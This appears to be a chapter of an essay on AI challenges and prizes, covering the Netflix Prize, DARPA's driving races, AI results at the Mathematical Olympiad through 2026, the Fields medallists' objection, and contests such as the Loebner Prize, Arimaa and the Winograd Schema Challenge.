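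The top of the range is harder to locate. Mani's figure for 2018 is 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 88 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have had about one death in the 96 million miles that Waymo's cars had covered by June 2025, which is too few for a useful comparison. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so they allow a useful comparison sooner. But these comparisons are with the average driver, and the best human drivers are safer.

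DARPA's own practical aim was military. In the defence authorization act for the 2001 fiscal year, Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In a ten-year review, DARPA (2014) named two companies developing driverless vehicles for the Marine Corps, but described nothing close to a third of the fleet. The military missed the goal, although five vehicles had completed the desert course, which was meant to represent a supply mission, a decade earlier.

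### The Netflix Prize and its score

Netflix launched its contest in October 2006. It released just over 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix kept back. The leaderboard showed each team's score on half of these. Netflix kept the scores on the other half hidden and used them to decide the prize, which limited how much a team could gain by tuning its program to the leaderboard.

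The score was the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For n predictions it is

RMSE = √[((p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₙ − rₙ)²) / n]

where p is a predicted rating and r is the real one. Suppose a program misses three ratings by half a star, half a star and two stars. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 4, their average is 1.5, and the RMSE is about 1.22. The average miss is only one star. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so a program does well by avoiding bad mistakes, even at the cost of many small ones.

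Netflix's own program, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9525. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent, just past the target. The typical error fell by less than a tenth of a star.

| Date | Best improvement on Cinematch | Gain since the previous date, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 8.43% | 8.43 |
| October 2008 | 9.44% | 1.01 |
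| July 2009 | 10.06% | 0.62 |

About 84 percent of the improvement came in the first year. A target of 8 percent would have ended the contest within that year, while a target of 11 percent might well have gone unclaimed when the five years ran out. How quickly the problem appeared to be solved therefore depended partly on the target Netflix picked. Gains were bound to shrink eventually because people rate films inconsistently. The same person may give a film three stars one month and four the next, and no program can predict that.

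### Matrix factorisation and blending

Imagine a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. The Netflix table had about 8.5 billion cells, and only 1.2 percent of them contained a rating. Matrix factorisation fills in the rest by giving each customer and each film a short list of numbers, called factors. A factor might turn out to measure something like how serious a film is, but nobody chooses the meanings in advance. The predicted rating is

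μ + b(customer) + b(film) + p · q

Here μ is the average of all ratings, the two b terms adjust for how generously the customer rates and how popular the film is, and p · q multiplies each of the customer's factors by the film's matching factor and adds the results. Suppose the overall average is 3.6, the film scores 0.4 above it, and the customer usually gives 0.3 less than others. If the customer's factors are 0.6 and 0.4 and the film's are 1.0 and −0.5, p · q is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 4.1 stars.

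A computer learns the factors from the known ratings. It starts with random values, predicts a rating, and adjusts the customer's and the film's factors slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for each known rating, passing through the data many times. A penalty on large values discourages overfitting. With 50 factors for each customer and each film, about 25 million numbers represent the 8.5 billion cells.

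The basic idea was older than the contest, but the contest did a lot to spread it. In December 2006 an entrant who called himself Simon Funk described a simple, fast version on his blog while he was near the top of the leaderboard, and many other teams adopted it. Netflix also offered a yearly progress prize of $50,000, whose winners had to publish their methods. Shared code and papers moved the field forward quickly, but they also made the teams' attempts less independent.

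Most of the later gains came from blending, or combining the predictions of many models. If two models have the same RMSE, e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their predictions has an RMSE of e√((1 + ρ)/2). Averaging two models at 0.90 with a correlation of 0.95 would give an RMSE of about 0.889, an improvement of just over 1 percent. If their errors were identical, averaging would not improve the RMSE at all. A mediocre model that makes unusual mistakes can therefore improve a blend more than a better model that resembles those already in it.

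The 2007 progress prize went to a blend of 107 sets of predictions, and the final entry combined hundreds. Blending also gave teams a reason to merge, since a rival's models were likely to make different mistakes. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos formed from three teams, from the United States, Austria and Canada. When it passed the 10 percent threshold in June 2009, other teams had 30 days to respond under the rules, and many of the remaining leaders joined forces as The Ensemble. The two teams' scores on the hidden ratings were the same to four decimal places, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

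### Why Netflix did not use the winning entry

Netflix never deployed the full winning blend. In 2012 two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained on the company's blog that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The company did use two methods from the first year, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Combined, they had an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.6 percent better than Cinematch and roughly three-quarters of the improvement that won the million-dollar prize. Both methods needed substantial work before Netflix could use them, because the contest data held 100 million ratings and Netflix had to handle more than 5 billion, with new ones arriving constantly.

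Netflix's business had also changed. Customers ordering DVDs by post wanted to know how much they would like a film a few days later. By 2012 most customers were streaming, and Netflix could see what they watched, when they stopped and what they looked for next. Its main task became choosing and ordering the few titles to show on a screen. A program that predicts ratings accurately can still do this badly, because much of its accuracy may concern films the customer would never choose. Entrants could not have corrected for this change because Netflix had fixed the target in 2006.

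It is uncertain whether the Netflix Prize sped up research on recommendation. Netflix released a far larger dataset than academics had had before, and publishing it without a prize would presumably have led to some of the same progress. Later re-tests also showed that researchers often compared new recommendation methods with badly tuned older ones, so published gains in this field need particular care.

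For Netflix, the contest was still a bargain. More than 40,000 teams registered, and about 5,000 submitted predictions. The winners of the first progress prize reported working over 2,000 hours, so they earned less than $25 an hour. Reed Hastings, the company's chief executive, told the New York Times that it was like getting PhDs for a dollar an hour. This was surely not a careful estimate, but the entrants, like the driving teams, evidently worked for more than the money.

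### The sequel that Netflix cancelled

Netflix had replaced customers' names in the data with random numbers. Two computer scientists at the University of Texas, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that this did not protect the customers. Their method started with a few facts an attacker might know about a person's viewing, such as some films, rough ratings and approximate dates. It compared these with every record, gave more weight to films few people had rated, and accepted the closest record only if it matched much better than the second closest.

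The researchers could uniquely identify 99 percent of the records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were accurate only to within two weeks. They also compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of IMDb, the film website, and found two people whose records matched very strongly. Publicly reviewing a handful of harmless films could therefore expose everything else a person had rated, including films that suggested their politics or sexuality.

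In 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, with data that would also have included customers' ages, sexes and postal codes. That December, a self-described closeted lesbian joined a lawsuit over the data released for the first contest, and the US Federal Trade Commission also raised concerns. Netflix settled the case and cancelled the second contest in March 2010. The burden of sharing the data had fallen partly on customers, who had not entered the contest.

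### Were people the main product?

The organisers' best defence of the driving races is that the races trained people. After the 2004 failure, this was almost the only achievement DARPA could point to. Scott Wadle, a DARPA liaison officer quoted in its ten-year review, said that the first race "created a community of innovators" whose new ideas led to the later advances. DARPA listed attracting newcomers among its goals for 2005, so the argument was not purely an excuse made afterwards. According to its report to Congress, applicants to engineering schools were citing the race as a reason for applying, and more than 1,000 people worked on the 43 teams in the qualifying trial.

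On this view, it matters little that the desert course was unrealistic, because the people who learned from it could move on to real roads, and several did. Levandowski was one of them, even though his motorcycle did not qualify. The Netflix Prize also had newcomers, including the winning team's two Canadian engineers, who had no background in recommendation systems when they entered.

The defence is weaker for the team leaders. Thrun had received DARPA money for more than eight years before his win, and had already worked with Whittaker on a robot that mapped abandoned mines. They were already roboticists, though the races probably turned them towards cars and showed Google whom to hire. Google's project would likely have started later without the races, but how much later is a guess. DARPA concedes in its own review that the effects are not easy to quantify. Testing the claim about training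 would require following the students on these teams and comparing their careers with those of similar students who never entered.

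## Mathematical olympiad challenges

Mathematical olympiads had been training young people for decades before AI researchers began using them to test machines. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, began in 1959. Contestants work on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) points out that contestants must give a rigorous proof, whereas many exams check only the final answer.

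The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gave AI researchers a ready-made test. Its organisers set new problems every year and keep them secret until the exam, so a model completed before then can't have been trained on the answers. Experienced markers grade the proofs, and hundreds of students sit the same paper, so researchers can compare a model's score with theirs. The problems need only school mathematics, but no standard procedure solves them.

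IMO scores cover only the upper part of the range of human mathematical ability. Epoch AI (2025) notes in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* that most high school students could not solve even one of the easier problems. The scale is also coarse because there are only six problems, and their difficulty changes from year to year. A gold medal required 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 30 would have won gold in 2024 or 2026 but only silver in 2025.

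### Formal proofs and proofs in ordinary language

A machine can write its proofs for people or for a computer. To prove in ordinary language that the sum of two even numbers is even, it can call the numbers 2m and 2n and observe that their sum is 2(m + n). In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, it must start from an exact definition of "even", supply m + n as the number the definition requires, and cite the rule of arithmetic that makes 2m + 2n equal to 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to judge whether it is convincing.

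This automatic check is very useful for training because a program can attempt millions of problems in Lean and learn from the attempts that the kernel accepts, much as AlphaZero learned chess from the games it won. But olympiad problems are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them, and a careless translation can make a problem easier. Far less mathematics is also available in Lean than in ordinary language. A model that works in ordinary language can learn from textbooks and papers, but a person or another model has to check its proofs, and a gap in a long argument is easy to miss.

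### The IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize

In 2019 Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and several colleagues, including Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which offered no prize money. The goal was to build an AI that could win a gold medal with formal proofs. The AI would receive the problems in Lean and have as much time as a student, with no limit on computing power. Lean's kernel had to check each proof within ten minutes, and there was no partial credit. Entrants had to release their program publicly before the first day of the olympiad, so that nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems.

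The trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023. Half of the money was for a grand prize, to go to the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in a contest the organisers approved. The rest was for progress prizes, which the organisers awarded through Kaggle contests. These were easier to run than an olympiad because every problem had a whole number as its answer, so a computer could mark the answers. They were also a weaker test, since a program can sometimes find the right number by experiment without being able to prove that it is correct.

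Numina, a non-profit group working with the AI company Hugging Face, won the first round in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 hidden problems. The runner-up solved 22. A team from the chip maker Nvidia won the harder second round in 2025, solving 34 of 50. The third round opened in November 2025 with a prize pool of about $2.2 million and took entries until April 2026. Its problems went up to full IMO difficulty, and answers could have five digits instead of three, cutting the chance of a lucky guess from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Nobody had won the grand prize when that round opened.

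### From 28 points to 42

Machine scores at the IMO rose from 28 to 42 in two years, and the methods changed too.

| Year | System | Points | Method | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Formal proofs, up to three days | Two mathematicians, using the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Ordinary language, within the time limit | The olympiad's markers |
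| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Ordinary language, within the time limit | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | General language model | The olympiad's markers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | Ordinary language, no tools | Three AI models, with human experts checking one proof per problem |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42 | Ordinary language, best of several runs | AI models, in a software company's test |

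In 2024 DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof combined a language model, which suggested steps in Lean, with a search method derived from AlphaZero's. It had trained on about a million problems that another model had translated into Lean, and during the contest it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. For geometry, AlphaGeometry 2 deduced everything that followed from a diagram, and when that wasn't enough, its language model proposed adding a point or a line. Together the systems solved four problems, including the hardest, and missed gold by one point. But experts first had to translate the problems by hand, as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges, and the computation took two to three days.

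A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six within the students' time limit. OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five. The software developer Simon Willison found the 2025 result much more impressive than the 2024 one because a single model had reached gold in the allotted time, without anyone first translating the problems.

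Epoch AI was less impressed. Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is brutal. He rated the five problems the models solved at 25 or below and the remaining one at 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the extra 7 points don't show that the new models were stronger. The proofs were also fairly routine. The easiest problem was about lines that cover a triangular grid of points, and the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show something a person can see, that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability new, since each had one submission per problem and made no logical mistakes in five proofs.

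The 2026 scores are better evidence of a rise in ability because that year's exam included problems that most students could not solve. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding software company Cline, gives the median contestant's score as 16, with zero on the third and sixth problems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of 666 contestants got full marks. The Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote announced perfect scores within days of the contest, and others soon followed.

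### Who marked the proofs

A score from the olympiad's own markers is worth more than one a company arranges for itself, as the self-assessment trap would suggest. In 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score of 35 points. OpenAI had not entered. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tried the problems after its model did well on related tasks, and that it had three former medallists mark the proofs. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a version of the contest that did not use natural language.

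OpenAI announced its score first, while DeepMind waited because the IMO's board had asked AI companies to give experts time to verify the results and students time to enjoy their success. Official marking also has limits. Dolinar told AFP (2025) that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

RedNote says that in 2026 it received the problems only after the students had finished, allowed no human help, and sent its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for marking. For most other 2026 scores, the company or a user chose the markers. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four models he tested each scored 42. One of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored only 35 in Cline's test. The difference may come from the markers, the instructions or luck.

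Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 more carefully. It had the model write four separate solutions to each problem and counted a solution as correct only if three AI models all accepted it. All 24 solutions passed. A model that gets each problem right nine times in ten has about a 53 percent chance of a perfect score on one paper, but only an 8 percent chance of getting all 24 solutions right. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because four attempts at the same problem aren't independent. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance by Anthropic, and gave each 7 points.

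Cline ran several attempts and kept each model's best score on each problem, which inflates the scores of unreliable models. A model that solves each problem half the time would average 21 points on a single attempt, but about 39 if the best of four attempts counted for each problem. Cline's cheapest gold is therefore somewhat less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), earned it by scoring 30 in a run that cost 12 cents.

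### Specialised systems and general models

In 2024, only a system built for olympiad mathematics could come close to a gold medal. By 2025, general language models had caught up or nearly caught up. Harmonic's program, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof did, solved the same five problems as the general models that year.

However, general models differ in how much they are prepared for the olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google's announcement, which says that the company gave its 2025 model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and hints on how to approach IMO questions. There is some evidence that such preparation was not necessary. Epoch AI mentions a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reported reaching gold with the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only a procedure for prompting the model and checking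 its work. In 2026, Cline used DeepSeek V4 Flash as released, with no further training on olympiad problems.

Formal proof remains useful even though general models overtook it at the olympiad. A marker can read a student's proof of a page or two in minutes, but a machine's proof of a new theorem may run to hundreds of pages, so having the kernel check it automatically is much more valuable.

Open entries in the AIMO contests trailed company models. OpenAI's o3 solved more than 40 of the 50 problems behind the second round's public leaderboard, a better result than any single Kaggle team had achieved in that round. The comparison was unfair to the teams because their programs had to finish all 50 problems in five hours on four modest graphics chips, while OpenAI could use as much computing power as it liked.

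By July 2026 the gap at the olympiad itself had narrowed. Three of the open-weight models in Cline's test scored 30, just above the gold cutoff, at a fraction of the price of the leading closed models. If those scores are right, publicly shared models could reach the standard that the AIMO grand prize requires. A company's own test would not count towards the prize, though, because the model must succeed in a contest that the organisers approve.

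### How much the challenges did

None of the record-setting systems met the conditions of the Grand Challenge. AlphaProof used Lean, but DeepMind kept it private and it took far longer than the rules allowed. The 2025 models were also private and did not write formal proofs. RedNote promised to release dots-note-3.0, but only after the olympiad. The challenge may still have made the target famous. OpenAI's researchers were working on olympiad problems in Lean by 2022. According to SpaceDaily, their colleague Alexander Wei called the company's 2025 score "a longstanding grand challenge in AI" when he announced it.

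The AIMO Prize can't have done much to attract the leading companies. Its fund was small next to their budgets, and a company would have had to share its model to claim the grand prize. DeepMind published the first version of AlphaGeometry in January 2024, two months after XTX announced the prize, so the work was already well advanced at the time of the announcement. The companies also had a commercial reason to pursue mathematics. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the industry has committed extraordinary resources because it considers theorem proving the key to more general reasoning.

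The olympiad would have existed without either challenge, so researchers could still have compared their programs with medallists, and companies would still have had a well-known result to advertise. OpenAI tried the 2025 problems only after its model had done well on related tasks, so the company may have picked the target because it was already close to reaching it.

By July 2026 many general models could win gold, some of them cheaply, so the special work that Google and OpenAI did for the 2025 olympiad probably brought a gold medal forward by a year at most. That estimate could be too low if the later models relied on training methods that the companies first developed for the olympiad. I would put more weight on the pace of general progress, since so many companies reached gold-medal level at about the same time.

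The AIMO Prize had a clearer effect on public research. Numina released about 860,000 problems with solutions, and Nvidia's team published its models and its own training data, which other groups could use. But both winning teams started from models that Chinese companies had released, so the contest built on company research more than it replaced it.

### What forecasters expected

In late 2021 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose whether an AI would win IMO gold, within the students' time limits, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky's estimate was closer to the outcome.

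If Christiano's forecast was exactly 8 percent and Yudkowsky's exactly 16, the usual way of scoring forecasts gives Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, of credit. Had no AI won gold by then, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 of a bit. One bit is the evidence in a single coin toss, far too little to settle their wider argument.

Other forecasters were further off. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave the same milestone a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent.

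General progress in language models explains these errors more simply than a failure to allow for the effort that a famous target attracts. Forecasters made a similar error about MATH, a benchmark of difficult high-school competition problems that had no prize. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for it. Forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of the problems by mid-2022, but a Google model solved 50 percent.

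Even optimists continued to underestimate progress. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished problems, in late 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent of them. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, forecast that models would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September, as he reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

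How fast AI's progress in mathematics looks depends heavily on the starting point. The rise from 28 points to 42 at the IMO took two years, which looks extremely fast. But a program called STUDENT could already solve school algebra word problems in 1964. Counted from then, machines took about 60 years to reach the top of the olympiad scale, and most of that time passed before anybody had set up a challenge.

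### From contest problems to research

By 2026 several systems had reached the maximum score, so the olympiad was of little further use for measuring progress. Unlike research problems, olympiad problems are also guaranteed to have a short solution that a well-trained teenager could find.

A group of mathematicians set up First Proof, a blind assessment of AI on problems from their own work. For a pilot round in February 2026, they published ten previously unreleased questions that they had already answered, and kept their proofs encrypted for a short time. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models in that round, but outsiders could not see how the companies had got their results.

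The organisers tightened the rules for the next batch, whose results came out in June. They accepted only publicly available models, which limited the field to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three academic systems. They paid experts to meet at Harvard and mark the answers over two days, a job that would normally take half a year or more. A proof passed if its author could easily repair any flaws, the same standard journals apply when they accept a paper with minor revisions.

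ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems right. The best system, IMProofBench from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven with the same ChatGPT model at its core. When that model got stuck, it could call other companies' models. Some of the gain therefore came from how the researchers organised the models' work. Scientific American reports that the system's query charges reached almost $1,000 in some cases.

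The systems were good at finding obscure references and at persisting with tedious calculations. On one problem, a model completed an approach that the mathematicians who set the problem had considered too laborious. The systems also produced a great many worthless arguments, and experts had to pick out the good ones. For a mathematician who does not already know the answer, a score of six or seven out of ten is therefore less useful than it sounds.

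Meanwhile, companies were turning to unsolved problems, which appeal to them because success needs no comparison with rivals and attracts wide news coverage. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. Like a contest answer, the counterexample was easy to check. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that verifying it was very quick, but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

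Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that AI solved another of the field's biggest open problems in early September. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-created solutions at once. Only four months earlier, First Proof's ten problems had been a demanding test.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued that AI companies' drive to use major open problems as a benchmark harms both mathematics and mathematicians. They accepted that language models can now solve such problems. Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed their declaration, published on Tao's blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

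The Fields medallists mainly argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. A famous problem matters because people usually have to invent new ideas to solve it. Other mathematicians then simplify those ideas over years of talks and discussion, until students can learn them. A company that wants only a verdict of true or false can get one without this work. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the medallists also complain that companies rush to announce solutions and fail to credit earlier work, and they worry about how students will develop the abilities they need for research.

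McCarthy had made much the same complaint about chess tournaments. The medallists' version is more serious in one respect, because chess players could keep playing after Deep Blue, but a mathematician can't be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved. An article from UC San Diego about the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement of mathematicians' principles on AI, describes a related risk. Researchers may choose questions because machines can handle them rather than because the questions matter, which is the diversion of effort that contest theory predicts.

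In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, including some whose proofs no one person could absorb. He sees building on a machine's verified proof as an extension of that habit. He compares the old problems with finding longitude at sea, which satellites now do for everyone. Nguyen's employer is one of the companies that the medallists criticise. His comparison is weaker than it looks, because sailors wanted to know their position, while mathematicians often want the explanation more than the result.

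M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but finds the declaration naive. He says nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' goals, and that universities themselves have spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they publish. He thinks the medallists should have used their influence to change those rewards. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, also declined to sign and explained why on his blog.

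Some mathematicians already see the harm that the medallists describe. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science says that people with no mathematical training are writing more and more papers about small problems that a language model solved for them, often without understanding the contents. This is one researcher's impression, and nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians understand less because of AI.

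*What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) gives a high school student's view that AI has hardly affected supervised contests or how well students do in them. But the cutoff for Canada's take-home qualifying test rose to a perfect score for the first time, and the organisers discontinued the test because they suspected cheating.

Ten days after the declaration, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its formation at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It asked companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. OpenAI's October release came about two weeks later. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of ignoring that request while using the advisory group's name to justify its work, and added that mathematicians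 had not asked for the solutions.

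## Contests that stalled or were overtaken by work done elsewhere

In chess, Go, protein structure prediction, desert driving and olympiad mathematics, machines reached a well-known goal. To judge fairly how well challenges, benchmarks and prizes focus research, we also need to examine contests that nobody won and contests whose goal was reached by people who had not entered.

### The Loebner Prize

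Hugh Loebner, a New York maker of theatre equipment, paid for a yearly Turing test named after him. Judges exchanged typed messages with people and programs, then ranked them from least to most human. The first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, offered $1,500 for the best program, and Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first to pass the full test. Six programs took part that year and three the next.

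None of the programs could have passed an unrestricted test, so the organisers limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic. The program mostly picked out keywords and repeated the judges' own phrases, as ELIZA had done in the 1960s. People expect whimsical talk to be disjointed, so its nonsense seemed deliberate. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person, and Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy.

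Shieber, a referee at the first contest, compared the competition to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever gets highest. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first round. Nobody can invent the wing within a year, so everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces that there has been little progress in flight. The contest's director had drawn much the same conclusion about AI from the 1991 event. Shieber disagreed, because research that would matter later did not yet help anyone win.

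The Loebner Prize continued to reward tricks. According to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, the programmer of the 1996 winner later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". The last contest took place in 2019, and nobody won the $100,000 prize in any year.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. OpenAI had not built the model to win a Turing test. Shieber was therefore right that the solution would come from outside the contest. However, he expected it to come from basic research on intelligent behaviour, and training ever larger networks to predict text looks at least as much like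 engineering as basic research.

### RoboCup and Angry Birds

RoboCup held its first tournament in Nagoya, Japan, in 1997. Its goal is for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human world champions at football by 2050. It offers no prize money for this. About 40 teams came to the first tournament, and recent ones have attracted several hundred, including school teams and entrants in events other than football.

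A committee makes RoboCup's rules harder each year. Early robots played on a table-tennis table, and later ones had to play without special lighting. This keeps the next step within reach, but it leaves no fixed scale for comparing robots from different decades. No robot team has come close to beating a professional soccer team. That isn't yet a failure, since the founders allowed 53 years, slightly longer than AI Impacts' estimate of the time chess programs took to cross the range of human skill.

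Robots also learn slowly because they fall over, break and have to play in real time, and simulation helps with these problems. In 2024 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind described small humanoid robots that had learned one-against-one football in simulation and walked nearly three times as fast as they did under a hand-written controller. The robots were not a RoboCup entry. RoboCup has also had useful by-products. Raffaello D'Andrea, who led Cornell University's champion teams, co-founded Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012.

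The Angry Birds competition looked much easier. In the video game, a player fires birds from a slingshot to knock down structures that shelter pigs. Small teams, mostly from universities, have competed since 2012, more for prestige than money. Their programs must play levels they have not seen before. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, the median AI researcher expected machines to beat the best human players at new levels within about three years, one of the earliest dates in the survey.

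That forecast was wrong. In about 2021, Cohn reported that people had dominated the yearly match against the machines, and that no deep-learning program had reached the semi-finals. The game is harder than it looks because a program doesn't know the exact physics and has infinitely many possible shots. A small error in the first shot also changes every later one.

It is unclear whether a current general model would win. Such models now learn some unfamiliar games very quickly, so machines may have surpassed the best Angry Birds players without anyone running a match to test this. When few people follow a contest, progress can go unrecorded there, and the contest can also fail to encourage it.

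### One programmer and the Arimaa Challenge

After Deep Blue's victory, Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa to be easy for people to learn but hard for computers to play. It uses a chess board and pieces, but a player may make up to four steps in a turn, which gives about 17,000 possible turns in a typical position. Looking two turns ahead means considering nearly 300 million sequences, compared with about 1,600 in chess. Players also choose their own starting arrangement, so a program can't rely on memorised openings.

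Syed offered $10,000 for the first program that could beat each of three strong human players in a three-game match on ordinary hardware. The hardware rule prevented a company from winning with a special-purpose machine, as IBM had in chess. Only a handful of programs competed each year, and people won every challenge match from 2004 to 2014. In 2015 Sharp, a program that David Wu had written largely on his own, won seven of its nine games and took the prize.

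Sharp searched ahead much as chess programs do, but it had learned from strong players' games which moves were worth examining, and it skipped most of the rest. McCarthy complained that chess programs had dropped human habits such as considering only a few promising moves. Sharp's result makes his proposal to limit computing power in tournaments look better, although Arimaa's huge number of moves would have pushed programmers to search selectively anyway.

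Arimaa's small community probably also made the prize easier to win. Few people had played the game seriously, and none for more than about 13 years, whereas the best chess players come from many millions of people, most of whom start as children. The best human Arimaa play was probably well below what more players could have reached with more time.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test that would be harder to cheat. In a typical question, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the program has to say who "they" are. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators. Levesque wanted questions that people could answer from common sense but programs could not answer by counting which words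 tend to occur together.

The software company Nuance offered a $25,000 prize for the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was held only once, in 2016. Four teams entered. To reach the round with real Winograd schemas, a program had to score 90 percent on an easier set of pronoun questions. The best program scored 58 percent, and nobody won the prize.

Within about three years, Cohn reports, the best language models were scoring around 90 percent on a standard set of 273 schemas. A simple way to use such a model is to replace "they" with each candidate in turn and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the complete sentences. The version in which the councilmen feared violence should get the higher probability, because a model trained on enough text has learned a good deal about what councils and demonstrators usually do, even if nobody trained it specifically on pronouns.

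The best-scoring models had extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar questions that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2019. Entrants in 2016 had no comparable training set. They also lacked the type of language model they needed, since Google published BERT, one of the first widely used examples, only in 2018. If the contest had been held every year until 2020, it would probably have had a winner and might now count as one of the famous successes.

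### The ARC Prize

The software engineer François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape or to continue a pattern behind an obstacle. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old rules should help very little. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

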